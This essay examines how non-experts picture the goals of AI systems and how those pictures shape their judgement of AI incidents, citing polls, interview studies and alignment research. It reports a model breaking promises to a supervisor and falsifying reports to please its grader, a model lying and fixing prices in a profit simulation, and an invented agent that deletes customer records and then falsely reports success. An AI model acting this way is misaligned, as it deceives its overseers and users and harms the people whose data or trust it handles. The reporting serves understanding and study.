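# How non-experts picture the goals of AI systems, and how this shapes their reading of AI incidents

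## What an AI system's goal is, and three ways people picture it

Most people who read that an AI system deceived its user, blackmailed an engineer or "went rogue" never see the system's instructions or its logs. They infer the cause from a mental model, a picture of how something works that a person uses to explain and predict what it does. Psychologists call a person's mental model of an intelligent machine a "theory of machine". Such a model can affect what people do even when it is inaccurate. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* points out that most people do not know how developers train a chatbot, yet their beliefs about it still shape how far they follow its advice.

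How people picture an AI system's goal matters most after an incident, when it determines who seems to be at fault and whether anyone expects the incident to happen again. An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds, in a test or in use. Judging these pictures requires a rough idea of what produces the system's behaviour.

### Where the behaviour comes from

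The systems in these stories mostly run on large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece. Engineers build a network of simple connected units and feed it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. No programmer writes down what the model should do in each situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, stresses this difference from ordinary software, which follows hand-written instructions.

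Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes vast amounts of text and learns to predict what comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that this takes more than word statistics. For example, to plausibly continue a story in which David secretly competes with his former colleague Linda for a job, a model must represent what David wants. In post-training, developers turn this general predictor into an assistant. They show it further examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's outputs and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. For programming tasks, the score often comes from an automatic test of whether the code works. "Reward" here means a number used to adjust the model.

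The company that deploys the finished model then writes standing instructions for it, and a user adds a task. If the system is an agent, developers have also connected the model to tools such as a web browser or a database, so that it can act over many steps. The model's behavior depends on all of this and partly on chance, since the same model can give different outputs to identical inputs.

### Three things called a goal

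"Goal" can therefore mean the assigned task, the quantity that training rewarded, or a tendency in the system's behaviour across many situations. People don't distinguish these in everyday talk, but they can differ in a trained system.

In an older video game experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, nobody could have told this tendency from the intended one, which was to go for the coin.

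In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a more troubling version of the same gap. They asked whether training by reward can leave a model inclined to please its grader, the process that scores its outputs. In one transcript, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the input indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model returns 4.

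A single transcript proves little, and a model's written reasoning often fails to match its final action. The team therefore worked by comparison. They took one model, made two copies, and trained each copy further on invented documents such as news articles and academic papers. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set the two preferences changed places. Both copies then faced a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed that tool to finish. The measure is a simple difference:

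grader gap = (rate of promise-breaking when the grader rewards completion) − (rate when the grader rewards honesty)

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the figures for two stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. Early in the run, copies given the documents about completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and copies given the documents in which the grader valued honesty broke it 24% of the time. Late in the run, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late model already broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before it was given any of the documents, so the documents about completion did not teach it to break promises. The documents about honesty nearly stopped it from doing so. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

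This is good evidence that reward can shape a tendency that is neither part of the assigned task nor intended by the developers. However, it comes from one training run, and from intermediate versions that had no safety training and are not the product people use. The tasks were mostly short programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model shows on a given range of inputs, and their definition leaves open whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

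### Instructions, habits and desires

Popular explanations of AI behaviour fall roughly into three groups, and each is partly right. One person may well use all three, depending on the system and the story.

The *instruction view* is the belief that an AI system does what its makers or users told it to do, by rule, script or lookup. This view fits older rule-based programs very well, and it fits part of what a modern agent does, because people write the agent's instructions and decide which tools it may use. It doesn't explain behaviour that no instruction covers, such as o3 siding with its grader against OpenAI's leadership.

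On the *habit view*, an AI system behaves as it does because training left it with certain tendencies. This view naturally explains behaviour that nobody requested and that serves no evident purpose. Marks and colleagues describe a small Claude model which, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it does, answered that it does not, and then corrected itself. They suspect the model has a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Habits can also spread beyond the training task. Training a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests can lead it to express a wish to harm humans in conversations that have nothing to do with code. This broader effect disappears if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. The word "habit" can mislead because it suggests a fixed reflex, whereas the late o3 model's conduct varied with what it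 had learned about the grader.

The *desire view* is the belief that an AI system acts because it wants, fears or intends something of its own. This view is useful for predicting behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise profit in a simulated business, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. People could have guessed this by asking what a ruthless profit-maximiser would do, and studying the model's internal computations would not have been quicker. But the model was assigned that goal, so the example supports the claim that it pursued a goal, not that the goal was its own. A model's statements about its desires are also weak evidence that it has them. Researchers once started Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a half-sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with making paperclips, the stock goal of dangerous machines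 in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had favoured that goal, and it is more likely that the model was completing a familiar story.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how one might predict the moves of a chess computer, and distinguished three strategies. Someone taking the *physical stance* works out what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This is impractical for a chess program but useful for predicting what the machine will do when it is unplugged. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes that the machine will do what it was designed to do, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery inside. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the machine as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given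 its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predict the action that would serve those wants. Only the intentional stance helps against a good chess program, because even the designers cannot follow the program in detail.

The instruction view is close to Dennett's design stance, and the desire view borrows the vocabulary of his intentional stance. The habit view has no matching stance. The closest parallel is Dennett's remark that when someone's behaviour can't be explained by reasons in the ordinary way, those who know the person well rely on the patterns of response they have observed, which is a kind of design stance. This situation is common with language models. They have a design in the sense that something in the weights produces the behaviour, but nobody wrote it, so people have to find it by watching what the model does.

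A stance is also a method, not a belief about what is true, so one can predict a chess program's moves from its "wants" and later repair it as a machine without contradiction. In 1971 Dennett thought it made no difference to the prediction whether one called the ascribed states beliefs or something else. But Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in abundance by ascribing beliefs and desires to it is a believer in the fullest sense of the word.

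### One deleted database, three readings

In an invented case, a retailer asks an agent to tidy its customer database and lets it merge, edit and delete records. The agent deletes 2,000 records, 300 of which belong to current customers. It then reports that the database is clean and that no customer data has been lost.

| | Instruction view | Habit view | Desire view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Somebody's instruction or script called for the deletion and for the message | Training left tendencies to clear away odd-looking records and to end tasks with good news | The agent wanted to look successful and hid the damage |
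| Fault | Whoever wrote the instruction or granted the access | The developer that trained the model, and the retailer that did not try it out first | The agent, and those who trusted it |
| Recurrence | Only under the same instruction | At some rate on similar tasks, for every customer of the same model | Wherever the agent has a motive and an opening, perhaps better concealed |
| Remedy | Correct the instruction, withdraw the access | Retrain, test on many tasks, check reports against the database | Confine the agent, monitor it or shut it down |
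| Supporting facts | The text calls for deletion, and the behaviour stops when that line goes | The behaviour recurs across runs and wordings, whether or not it achieves anything | The behaviour shifts with what it would achieve, and keeps serving one end |

The exact instructions come first because they are the easiest to check. Suppose they contain the line "remove customers with no purchase in twelve months", and the 300 people hold subscriptions that the retailer records elsewhere. Then the instruction view is right about the deletion but doesn't explain the report, and the two may well have different causes.

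The retailer can't tell from one run whether the false report is common or rare, so the next step is to restore a copy of the database and set the same task fifty times. If the false report appears in 45 runs, the system has a strong tendency to produce it. If it appears in only one, the system still produced it, but there is much less reason to expect it to do so everywhere.

The most informative step is to change the instructions and run the task again. The retailer might forbid deletion without approval, or announce that an auditor will compare the number of records before and after. If the false report disappears only when somebody is going to check, an aim explains it better than a blind habit of cheerful endings. Højmark and colleagues applied the same logic to o3. They put the information into training documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its prompt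 as a test, and behave as the tester seems to want. The model in the retailer's experiment could do the same.

The log also matters, because a report is deceptive only if the agent had received information about the loss before it reported. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) draws on an old philosophical point that the same act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. A person who knocks over a cup of coffee while reaching for a book intends to reach for the book but not to spill the coffee. Similarly, an agent may have intended to delete duplicate records and deleted customers by mistake, in which case it would be wrong to call the deletion sabotage.

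### When a reading is a misreading

A misreading is a conclusion about an incident that its primary record contradicts or does not establish. The primary record consists of the instructions, the logs and any repeated or altered runs. If the retailer's instructions prohibited deletion, "it only did what it was told" is a misreading. So is "it set out to ruin the company" if the only evidence is one log from one run. Dismissing behaviour that the system produced without being told to is as much an error as treating a clumsy clean-up as a deliberate plot. A reading that later proves true was still a misreading if the record did not support it when the reading was first published.

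Saying that an AI system "wanted" something is not necessarily a mistake, because experts dispute how far such talk is literally true. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states, and on that definition finds good reasons to see many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews a wide range of philosophical accounts and reaches a similar conclusion about agents built on language models, though it concedes that a theory tying belief to a human-like inner constitution might exclude them. *AI and World Models* (2026) denies that language models have any beliefs or feelings and treats the intentional stance as a source of error among users. The o3 results seem to count against that denial, because the model acted on what it had learned about the grader much as a person acts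 on a belief. Defenders of the denial can reply that a system can act as if it believes something without believing it.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept "as-if" descriptions of goals and use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence. They treat human-like intention as a separate question that needs its own evidence. Marks and colleagues raise a further question about who would have the desires. They compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character, whose goals one can sensibly discuss without ascribing them to the author. They leave open whether there is any agency beyond the character.

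Someone who accepts that an AI system has desires must still work out what they are. Observers of animals can usually start from known drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and infer beliefs from behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain, so several combinations of the two could explain the same behaviour.

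Specialists still say that AI systems "want" things. *Fitness-Seekers*, an article by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that a reward-seeker "wants high reward on the current episode", and warns that similar motivations are about as plausible. Specialists use this wording as shorthand for a pattern of behaviour they can test. Bridewell observes that such loose language leaves readers to work out how the words apply, and that experts misunderstand it too. Someone who reads in a newspaper that an AI agent "wanted" to hide a loss cannot tell whether anyone ran the task again.

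## Lookup, script or training: what people think produces an AI's behaviour

Two-thirds of the Americans in a 2025 poll thought that a chatbot either looks up its answers in a database or recites them from a script. Both beliefs are forms of the instruction view, since somebody would have to fill the database or write the script. The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, ran the poll of 2,301 adults with Tavern Research in August. They weighted the answers to represent the country and released the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses that dataset and reports the answers to two questions about mechanism.

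| Question | Answer chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What a chatbot does when it responds | Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guesses what words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| | Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | Passes on what a human in the background writes | 6% |
| How AI learns to write | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for writing | 33% |
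| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |

The second set of answers adds up to only 95%, and the reanalysis does not account for the rest. Even so, the two questions together suggest that people do not divide neatly into those who think an AI follows instructions and those who think it has learned habits. More people said that the system learned from vast amounts of text (39%) than said that it answers by predicting words (28%), so at least 11% of respondents believe that it learned this way but answers by lookup, by script or through a human writer. These beliefs are compatible if the machine stores what it reads on the internet during training and fetches the right passage when someone asks.

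A single multiple-choice question can show which of four sentences people find most plausible, but not how firmly they believe it. The four shares add up to 100%, so people without any view apparently had to pick an answer too. If everyone had guessed blindly, each answer would have drawn about 25%. The 28% who chose word prediction is close to that, but only 6% chose the human writer, so most respondents were not guessing blindly. The margin of error is 3.2 percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between lookup and word prediction.

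People who think a chatbot looks up its answers are also partly right. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and users may see them list their sources. But the model still composes the reply, so it is a mistake to think the exact answer already exists somewhere.

In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction view more directly by asking 2,519 US adults in October 2025 whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed at least somewhat, 33% disagreed and 25% did neither. Agreement is well below the 66% who had chosen lookup or script two months earlier, but the questions differ. Someone may think that a chatbot looks things up and still expect it to do things nobody asked for, while someone else may agree with the sentence only because a chatbot waits for a prompt. Disagreement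 is just as hard to interpret, because people who disagree could think that training left odd tendencies or that the machine has a will of its own.

Open-ended questions avoid suggesting an answer. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on a pilot survey of 250 people from Prolific, an online recruitment service. Before showing them any definition, researchers at the institute, which studies how the public thinks about social issues, asked them to define AI themselves. Four themes recurred:

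- AI mimics human intelligence and can do what humans do.
- Humans create AI, and it needs human input, programming and design.
- AI is computation, such as machine learning or mathematical algorithms.
- AI is a sentient, autonomous entity.

The human programming theme comes closest to the instruction view, and the sentient entity theme belongs to the desire view. The computation theme is harder to place, because someone who writes "machine learning" may understand training clearly or may only know the phrase. The institute does not report what share of responses fell under each theme and collected no demographic data, so the pilot is evidence of what comes to mind without prompting, but not of how common each idea is.

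### What users draw and describe

Interviews give a better idea of what people mean by such answers. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) reports on 25 two-hour interviews that FrameWorks held with members of the US public in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The interviews focused on policing, child welfare and health care, where officials and doctors use algorithms to predict risks. Participants spoke of what such a system is "fed" and what it "spits out", but had little idea of what happens in between. Many thought intelligence meant storing and retrieving information, and reasoned that a computer with access to the whole internet must know more than any person. They pictured prediction as a kind of seeing, either through cameras that catch a crime as it happens or as a fortune teller sees the future.

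The FrameWorks Institute says in a methods supplement that 25 interviews are enough to find ways of thinking that recur across groups, but too few for a statistically representative sample. Only one of the 25 participants had no education beyond high school. The institute also wanted to help advocates talk about bias in AI, and it based its list of what the public ought to understand partly on interviews with 11 researchers and advocates. Some of the "obstacles" it reports may therefore be political disagreements, though not knowing what happens between input and output is more clearly a gap in knowledge.

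People who use chatbots give more detailed accounts. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 users, nearly all of ChatGPT, and asked them to draw how the system handles their input. Eight described what the researchers call a "super searcher", which looks for keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. One of the eight imagined fixed rules that match keywords to entries, and another assumed that humans help produce the replies. Four others gave an account the researchers call "magic", in which a message goes in and an answer comes out. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a single trained model that produces the reply word by word, with an element of chance.

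The lookup picture also appears in other interviews. *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023) describes people who used an AI chat alongside ordinary web search, several of whom assumed that the chat was summarising the top search results. Four interviewees in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) called ChatGPT a data mining or scraping tool, although their descriptions also included predictive algorithms. According to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health often assumed that the system rephrased online sources or searched databases. These are small studies of volunteers, but the same picture appears across several years and very different tasks, and the participants were not given a list of answers. The interviews therefore make Searchlight's result more believable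 than a second poll with the same question would.

*Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 21 users went through the steps of booking a hotel, once with Google's Gemini and once with ChatGPT, and then drew where they thought their data went. For Gemini, four users drew the chatbot as the main actor, passing their details to Google. Four saw it as an interface to Google, and another four treated Gemini and Google as the same thing. The other nine left Google out and drew the chatbot dealing directly with the hotel service. For ChatGPT, all 21 left out OpenAI and drew the chatbot dealing directly with Expedia, the travel site. The researchers suggest this was partly because the Expedia logo appeared on the screen.

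If people build their picture from what they see on the screen, they are unlikely to include training, which happened months earlier and leaves no visible trace. None of the four types of drawing includes it, but this is weak evidence that people are unaware of training, because the researchers had asked about the flow of data during a booking, which gave people no reason to draw how the system was trained.

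Training did come up when Zhang and colleagues asked their interviewees what happens to a user's input afterwards. Ten participants thought it becomes training data and could influence later answers. Eight thought it serves as a sign of quality, so the system learns which answers satisfied people and gives more like them. This belief resembles reinforcement learning from human ratings, and it is the closest that participants in these studies came to the idea that reward shapes behaviour. Even so, some participants still described a kind of lookup, in which the system stores well-rated answers and reuses them when somebody asks a similar question.

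None of these researchers asked whether people think training could make a system evasive, flattering or reckless. There is fair evidence on how people think a chatbot produces its words, but almost none on how they think it comes to behave as it does, which is the part of the habit view that matters most for incidents.

### Partial truths among experts

Specialists simplify too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) examines slogans that circulate among researchers, journalists and publishers, and explains what each gets right. Lin collected no data from participants, so the paper doesn't show how common these beliefs are. It is more useful for checking which survey answers should count as correct.

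The "correct" answer in Searchlight's poll was word prediction, yet the first misconception on Lin's list is that a language model is just autocomplete. The autocomplete description is right about how models learn, but it leaves out the surrounding product, which can run the model's output as a command and put the result into the next prompt. This loop can make decisions even though the model only predicts words at each step. A person who knows only that chatbots guess the next word would have little reason to expect one to delete a database.

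The lookup picture is close to another misconception on the list, that models just memorise their training data. Models do sometimes reproduce passages word for word, and Lin advises checking whether a particular output matches a training text. Lin also distinguishes three places where a system can hold information: the weights, which are the connection strengths that stay fixed once training ends; the context, which is the text the model receives for the task at hand; and external stores such as logs and databases. Only an external store resembles the database that 45% of Searchlight's respondents had in mind.

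Lin describes another mistake that combines the instruction and habit views. People accept that companies train a model to behave well, but imagine the result as a removable safety filter over a neutral core. This training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Many products also have separate filters, which makes the mistake easy to make. The other three misconceptions are that models can only produce the average of the internet, that they remember everything or nothing about a user, and that they either think like humans or understand nothing.

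Lin's list omits the belief that programmers write the rules, although a third of Searchlight's respondents chose that answer. Lin started from slogans and policies, mostly written by people who already know that models learn from data. Someone explaining an incident to the general public cannot assume that their audience knows this.

### What each picture predicts when a system fails

Each picture leads people to look for a different fault. People who picture an AI as following instructions expect a failure to come from a bug in the program, a bad order from the user or a bad entry in the data.

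Conklin and colleagues report that participants in the 2020 interviews overwhelmingly put harm down to "glitches and inaccuracies", which they saw as exceptions in an otherwise accurate technology. On this view, failures are rare, and an engineer can end the problem by finding and fixing the faulty line of code. That is true of the ordinary software around a model, such as a permission setting that lets an agent delete records it should only read. But the model itself has no faulty line to fix, because it produces false answers by the same process as true ones. This kind of failure may recur across many tasks, and a patch for one example may not fix the others.

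People who regard AI as a tool are likely to suspect a bad instruction when something goes wrong. According to the FrameWorks Institute's 2026 brief, people still see AI as objective and its harms as departures from the norm, and they blame whoever was using it. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which draws on polling of more than 10,000 Americans, the main reasons people gave for calling AI unsafe were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation.

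If a bad instruction causes a failure, a better instruction should fix it. Few people believe the strongest form of this. In Eom and colleagues' survey, only 18% of respondents agreed that with a well-written prompt "AI will always tell you the truth", and 51% disagreed. Only 15% thought that AI makes things up solely when someone uses it in a bad way. However, the words "always" and "only" make these statements easy to reject, so a person who blames the prompt for most failures could still disagree with both. Blaming the prompt can't explain cases where the instruction was clear and the system did something else, as when a model from OpenAI's o3 training run returned 4 to a user who had asked for an odd number.

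If a chatbot looks up its answers, a wrong answer should come from a source that somebody can find and correct, and the same question should return the same wrong answer until they do. This describes a chatbot that searches the web and repeats a false page reasonably well. It fails when the model composes a falsehood that no source contains, such as a reference to a book that nobody wrote. Correcting a web page also doesn't change a model that answers from its weights, at least until the developer retrains it. Most of Eom and colleagues' respondents rejected the idea that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up (68% disagreed and 9% agreed). They may still hold the lookup picture, because anyone who thinks that a chatbot copies from the internet has good reason to expect errors.

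The habit view directs attention to the developer, and first to bad data. Many people already accept a simple version of this. Participants in the 2020 interviews insisted that accurate results require accurate data. Conklin and colleagues reply with the example of predictive policing. Arrest records may be accurate, but police arrest people of colour more often because of systemic racism, and an algorithm that learns from the records will direct still more policing at the same communities. Checking the records for false entries would not reveal the fault, which is the use of arrests as a measure of crime.

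Even someone who examines the training data carefully may not be able to tell what habit a model will learn from it. In the experiments with insecure code, some models went on to express a wish to harm humans, while others trained on equally insecure code did not. The only difference was how the requests in the training data were worded.

The habit view's other explanation is a badly chosen reward. If developers reward the wrong thing, the system should do whatever scored well, for every customer and on many tasks. Simpler systems can go wrong in a similar way when their target is poorly chosen. In group discussions, the FrameWorks Institute used the example of health insurers that judge a patient's need for care by past spending. Black families in the United States have historically spent less because of lower incomes and worse access to care, so spending is a poor measure of their need.

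But a model can learn a bad habit even when the reward is fine, as happened in the video game experiment with the coin, where the levels were too much alike. And not every bad output reflects a habit. Lin distinguishes the range of outputs a model has learned to give from the one a user happens to see, and one strange reply may be a rare draw from that range. In that case, attributing the reply to something that went wrong in training overexplains it.

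Nobody has measured how often the public thinks of reward. The reported answers to Searchlight's question about learning include reading, rules and typed-in answers, but not scores or ratings.

### Whether experience improves the picture

People who use chatbots are hardly better at saying how they work. Among regular users in Searchlight's poll, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose lookup, almost the same as in the whole sample. If these are the 30% who use chatbots at least sometimes, they number about 690, and the margin of error for them is closer to six points than three, so users could still have a small advantage but not a large one. Users were also slightly less likely than non-users to know that "hallucination" means making things up (49% against 52%). They did better on how AI learns to write, as did college graduates and the youngest adults. These groups probably overlap, so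 using chatbots may not be why users did better.

Eight of the 19 participants in Zhang and colleagues' study used a chatbot daily. Three of the eight described a trained model, and all three had technical backgrounds. The four people who gave the "magic" account were all daily users. One of them had tried four services besides ChatGPT, for purposes from therapy to programming, and said of how it works, "I just use it. I mean, I never thought about that before." So small a sample proves little, but the pattern is consistent with the poll.

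People do learn from using chatbots that these systems make mistakes. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 53% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, and 74% agreed that even a definitive answer might be wrong. Only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say that AI is hallucinating. Knowing that chatbots are unreliable may be enough for everyday use, but to judge an incident, a reader also needs some idea of why they are unreliable.

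Experience can even strengthen a wrong picture. *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), a study of people who analysed data with a chatbot, points out that replies vary by chance. A user who rewrites a prompt according to some theory may therefore get a better answer by chance and take it as confirmation of the theory. If a prompt works half the time whatever its wording, someone who rewrites it after a failure has a 75% chance of success within two rewrites. To find out whether the wording mattered, they would have to resend the old prompt just as often, which few people have any reason to do. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants noticed that answers got much better during a conversation and concluded that ChatGPT had built a personal model of her. A simpler explanation is that the earlier messages were still in the context.

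Experience may do more to change how people interpret a strange reply. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports a 2025 study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, in which people with a computer science background or heavy use of language models treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord, found the answer uncanny and became more afraid of AI in general. Because the finding combines people with a computer science background and heavy users, it doesn't separate the effect of practice from that of education. None of the studies described here followed the same people as they gained experience.

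Experienced users' tendency to dismiss a garbled answer as an error is probably the better reaction when it happens once. It is less suitable for recurring behaviour, because a user who dismisses each case has no reason to count them.

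## When people say that a machine wants something

When a chatbot refuses a request, someone who pictures it as a database may still say that it doesn't want to help. Asking people how a chatbot works doesn't reveal how seriously they mean such a remark, so psychologists use other methods to measure whether people believe that machines want things. Some ask people why a machine did something and examine the words they use. Others ask directly whether machines have minds, or describe an AI with certain mental capacities and record how readers respond.

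In one experiment, most explanations of a robot's actions referred to what it perceived, knew or wanted. Yet in a national survey, the typical American put the chance that any AI system had experiences at 5%. These results seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things, and partly because people claim very little when they use a word like "wants".

### How people explain what a robot did

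Studies of explanation use a scheme from research on how people explain each other's behavior. If a woman sneezes, people look for a cause, such as dust. If she waters a plant, they look for her reasons, which may be beliefs (she thought the soil was dry) or desires (she wanted to save the plant). They may also mention the background to her reasons, such as her growing up on a farm, or something that made the action possible, such as a working tap. A speaker can name the mental state ("she wanted to save it") or leave it out ("to save it").

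Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* cites an experiment by de Graaf and Malle (2019) as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use to explain people, rather than switching to a vocabulary of circuits and code.

In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) tested whether this depends on what the robot looks like. They showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots: a Toyota machine with a gripper arm, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. Each participant read descriptions of ten things the robot had done around the house, such as hanging out the washing, and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each. Kopecka and Such then sorted the 1,800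 answers by whether they implied a mental capacity.

Most did, even for the machine with the gripper arm (64%, compared with 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine). Nearly all of these answers referred to perception, thinking or desire. Only four answers in the whole study mentioned a feeling, and two mentioned a choice between alternatives.

The share of answers that express the desire view is certainly smaller than 64%, because the coding scheme counts a lot as mental:

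| Answer (shortened) | How Kopecka and Such classified it | View it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The robot wants to look after the user's health | Desire, human-like | Desire view |
| To keep the plant healthy | Desire, human-like | Desire view, or a purpose the designers gave it |
| The fridge was empty | Perception, human-like | Any of the three |
| It has learnt when coffee is made | Thinking, human-like | Closest to the habit view |
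| It has been programmed to separate lights and darks | Instruction, not human-like | Instruction view |

"The fridge was empty" counts because the robot must have perceived that it was empty, but the same answer would explain why a simple sensor placed an order. Participants also wrote what they expected a robot to tell them, which may differ from what they believed. A robot built to talk to people might well say it noticed a crease in a shirt, whatever goes on inside it.

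The near absence of feelings is more informative, because the scheme would have counted them. It fits the usual pattern in research on mind attribution, the study of how far people credit something with mental capacities. People grant robots some agency, the ability to plan and intend, much more readily than experience, the ability to feel. But housework gives little occasion to mention feelings, even when a human does it, and Kopecka and Such did not ask how people would explain the same chores done by a human. People might mention fear more often if the story were about an AI that threatens somebody to avoid being shut down.

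The robot's appearance had a weak effect. Among other differences, participants were less likely to say that the user had asked for the action when the robot looked more human. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may see a human-like robot less as a tool that takes orders. Participants mentioned programming about equally often for all three robots.

Other researchers supply the explanations and let people choose between them. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo stories about the humanoid robot iCub. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation, such as calibration or a malfunction, and a mental one, such as curiosity or desire. The average rating was 40.73 on a scale from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental).

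Among the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, so the average of 41 doesn't mean that people found both explanations fairly plausible. But each person's average usually lay somewhere in the middle, which means most of them must have treated the same robot as a mechanism in some stories and as something with a mind in others.

Average scores varied widely between stories, from 10 for the most mechanical to 78 for the most mental. By the published averages, the eleven stories with one human scored 54, and the 21 listed as having no human scored 35. The presence of a person can't be the whole explanation, because the robot did different things in these stories and the two stories with two humans scored only 29. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that the number of humans made no difference, but their analysis examined which stories drew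 similar patterns of answers, and it could have missed a difference in averages. If the presence of a person does encourage mental explanations, reports of AI incidents should encourage them too, because these reports usually include an engineer, a customer or a supervisor.

*The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) later refined the questionnaire, but people still judge a mental description against a mechanical one. This scale has no place for the habit view, so someone who thinks that training left iCub with a tendency to look at faces has to choose between calibration and curiosity as the explanation. Kopecka and Such's scheme has a similar weakness, because it classifies learned behaviour as thinking.

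Stories about deception involve a more demanding kind of attribution, because a system needs some representation of what another party believes to deceive them or to see through their deception. Thellman and de Graaf report an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a person trying to trick Pepper, another humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. About 19% of viewers explained what the robot did next by saying that it believed it was being deceived. They probably credited Pepper with too much, since robots of this kind arguably have no such beliefs about other minds. The other 81% did not explain the robot's behavior this way, even though the video showed an attempted deception.

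### What people answer when asked about machine minds

Science fiction may not be the main source of the desire view, since few people mention it when asked what AI brings to mind. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology they first think of when they think of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). Only 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, while about three in ten named chatbots.

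Chatbots come to mind first for far more Americans than robots or science fiction do, but this finding does not establish what people think drives a chatbot. Someone may think first of *The Terminator* and consider it nonsense, or think first of ChatGPT and feel sure that it has a will.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked about minds directly. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults, chosen to represent the country, and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. By subjective experience they meant that a system perceives and feels things from a point of view of its own. Some respondents then gave the probability that an AI system with this ability would exist by certain dates, and respondents also estimated the chance that none ever will. The median answers were:

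| | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Exists now (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| Exists by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Exists by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Will never exist | 25% | 10% |

The public and the researchers differ less than one might expect. The public's mean estimate for 2024 was 16% and its median was 5%, so a minority must have given high probabilities. Since then, the systems have changed and far more people have heard a lot about chatbots, so the figures for "now" may be different today.

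Folk psychological studies of particular chatbots seem to show the opposite. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that most US participants attributed at least some consciousness to large language models. Dreksler and colleagues cite the same work among surveys showing that people are sceptical about current systems. Both descriptions can fit the same answers, because a person who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels something has not ruled it out but still considers it very unlikely.

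Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who were more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to it. This adds to the doubt about whether experience improves people's picture of AI, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who sense a mind in a chatbot may spend more time with it.

*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which people read dialogue from a language model. Passages where the model reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion did more to make it seem conscious than passages that displayed knowledge. But the same feature could make a model seem more conscious to some readers and less conscious to others. A transcript in which a model discusses its own motives could therefore convince one reader that the model is conscious and another that it is just reciting.

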